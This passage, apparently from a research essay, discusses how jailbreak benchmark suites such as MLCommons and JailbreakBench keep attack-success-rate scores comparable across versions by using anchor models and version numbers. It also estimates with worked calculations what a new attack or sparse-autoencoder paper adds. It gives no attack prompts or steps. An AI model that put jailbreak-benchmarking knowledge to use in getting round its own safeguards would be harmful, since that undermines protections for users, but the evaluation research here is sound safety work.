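| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 6 | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 15 | 82% |

A paper that tested a single attack on GPT-OSS-120B could have found the model almost invulnerable or very easy to break, depending on the attack. The joint run shows this, but it ranks models more reliably than attacks, because every model faced the same 30 attacks, while each attack kept the settings from its own paper and some had more attempts than others.

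### Changing a suite without losing its history

Without updates, a suite's attacks and targets go out of date and its known faults remain, but changing the suite means new scores can't be compared with old ones.

Suppose model A has an ASR of 20% on version 1 of a suite, and a newer model B has 30% on version 2. B looks less safe. The maintainers then run A on version 2 and get 35%. With subscripts for the versions, the apparent difference splits into two parts:

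$$B_2 - A_1 = (B_2 - A_2) + (A_2 - A_1).$$

B is 5 points safer than A, but the new version adds 15 points to A's score, so the overall difference is −5 + 15 = 10 points. Model A is an anchor, a model the maintainers run on both versions to measure the effect of the change.

A single anchor is enough only if the change affects all models about equally. Because judges make different mistakes on different models, maintainers should use several anchors, ideally including one that refuses almost everything and one that refuses little. The anchors should have downloadable weights so that they stay available unchanged. To compare attacks across versions, maintainers should also carry over a few old attacks.

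Without anchors, a change in scores between versions of a suite is hard to interpret. The MLCommons resilience gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, but *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns that the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models in the new run had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old result, so much of the fall may come from adding large, more resistant models.

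MLCommons uses a reference model within each release. It divides a model's unsafe rate by the reference model's and grades the result. For example, if 12% of a model's responses are unsafe and the reference's rate is 10%, the ratio is 1.2 and the grade is "Good". This partly corrects for a judge that is too strict or too lenient with every model. However, the reference is the second-best of the smaller models on prompts without attacks, so it can change when the selection of models changes. Running the old reference again in version 1.1 would make grades easier to compare between releases.

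Version numbers show readers when scores may not be comparable. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives each test a version such as 2-A. The number goes up whenever a change could make results non-comparable, including a bug fix, a new prompt template or a different scoring rule. The letter changes when users have to run the test differently. A reader can therefore compare results from 2-A and 2-B but not from 2-A and 3-A. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* also requires contributors to describe changes that affect users. Version numbers don't measure how much a change shifts scores, so anchors are still necessary. *Jailbreak Foundry* describes plans to combine numbered releases with tests that check whether old results still hold.

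Maintainers also have to decide when to retire parts of a suite. They can drop an attack from the standard run once it fails on every current model, because it no longer helps to compare them. They can also drop a model that complies with most plain requests, since it is no longer useful for comparing attacks. Both should stay in an archive, where they can serve as anchors. JailbreakBench could archive Vicuna and Llama 2 and add newer models as its main targets. Maintainers should remove faulty requests from the standard set as soon as someone finds them.

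### What one more attack paper adds

The following calculation uses invented round numbers to show when a suite increases the value of a new paper. It does not estimate the value of any real suite.

Suppose 30 attacks already exist, and a new one has an ASR of 60% on 100 requests. Without a suite, its inventors rerun three of the older attacks in their own setup. With a suite, they can compare it with stored results for all 30. Two ASRs near 50%, each from 100 requests, need to differ by about

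$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.14,$$

or 14 points, before a reader can be fairly confident that the attacks differ. (Using the same requests for both attacks lowers this threshold somewhat.) If the older ASRs are spread evenly from 0% to 90%, about 21 of the 30 are far enough from 60%, compared with two of the three.

A clear difference is useful only if it also holds for the models that the reader cares about. Let $D$ be the number of clear differences and $p$ the probability that each one points the same way on those models. The expected number of correct conclusions minus misleading ones is

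$$V = D(2p - 1).$$

If $p$ is 0.5, the results are no better than coin flips and $V$ is zero. The table assumes that a team using its own setup tests a current model, with $p = 0.9$, and that building the suite, including running the 30 older attacks, takes as much work as ten ordinary papers. The suite breaks even when the papers that use it have produced as much value as the same total work would have produced without it.

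| Situation | $V$ per paper, own setup | $V$ per paper, suite | Papers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older ASRs from 0% to 90%, current target ($p = 0.9$) | 1.7 | 16.5 | 2 |
| Older ASRs from 0% to 90%, outdated target ($p = 0.55$) | 1.7 | 2.1 | about 40 |
| Older ASRs all from 50% to 70% | 0 | 0 | never |

The suite is very worthwhile in the first case, hardly worthwhile in the second and useless in the third. In the third case, using 400 requests instead of 100 would lower the threshold to 7 points and make about nine of the 30 attacks distinguishable. In the second case, more requests would only measure the wrong thing more precisely, so the suite needs a new target model.

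The calculation overstates the advantage of suites for a reader who only wants to know the strongest attack. That reader doesn't need 21 comparisons, because an attack that beats the previous best also beats the rest. The reader does still need a comparison with the previous best, and if the inventors picked their three baselines at random, they would have only a 10% chance of including it.

It also assumes that results for all 30 older attacks are available. If each attack comes from a separate paper, the number of comparable pairs is roughly proportional to the square of the share of papers that use the suite. Thirty papers form 435 pairs. If only half of them use the suite, 105 pairs are comparable, or 24%. If all 30 use a suite but divide evenly among three, 135 pairs are comparable, or 31%. Three good suites can therefore be much less useful than one. Maintainers can avoid this problem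 by rerunning the older attacks themselves, which is much less work with agents like those in *Jailbreak Foundry*.

### What one more SAE paper adds

Suppose a team invents an eighth SAE architecture and tests it against SAEBench's seven on the six metrics that Chanin audited, for a total of 42 comparisons. If the new SAE leads each of the others by 0.01 on every metric, only its leads on sae-probes with one latent and on RAVEL exceed the smallest reliable difference for a single run, so 14 comparisons are usable. If it leads by 0.04, its leads on automated interpretability and the original sparse probing also exceed that threshold, for 28 usable comparisons. SCR and TPP add none in either case because both failed Chanin's audit. A team that trained two other architectures itself and reported two metrics would have at most four comparisons.

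The suite also saves work. If the team can use the stored SAEs, it has to train only six new ones instead of 48 to test every architecture at six levels of sparsity. Running all of SAEBench's tests takes 110 minutes per SAE, so scoring the new ones takes 11 hours instead of 88.

These counts are optimistic because the thresholds ignore random variation between training runs. This omission may matter little for a very different architecture, but for a small change to an existing one, a single training run may support almost none of the 28 comparisons. For a reader who wants to detect a known concept, one comparison with an ordinary probe is more useful than even 28 reliable wins over other SAEs.
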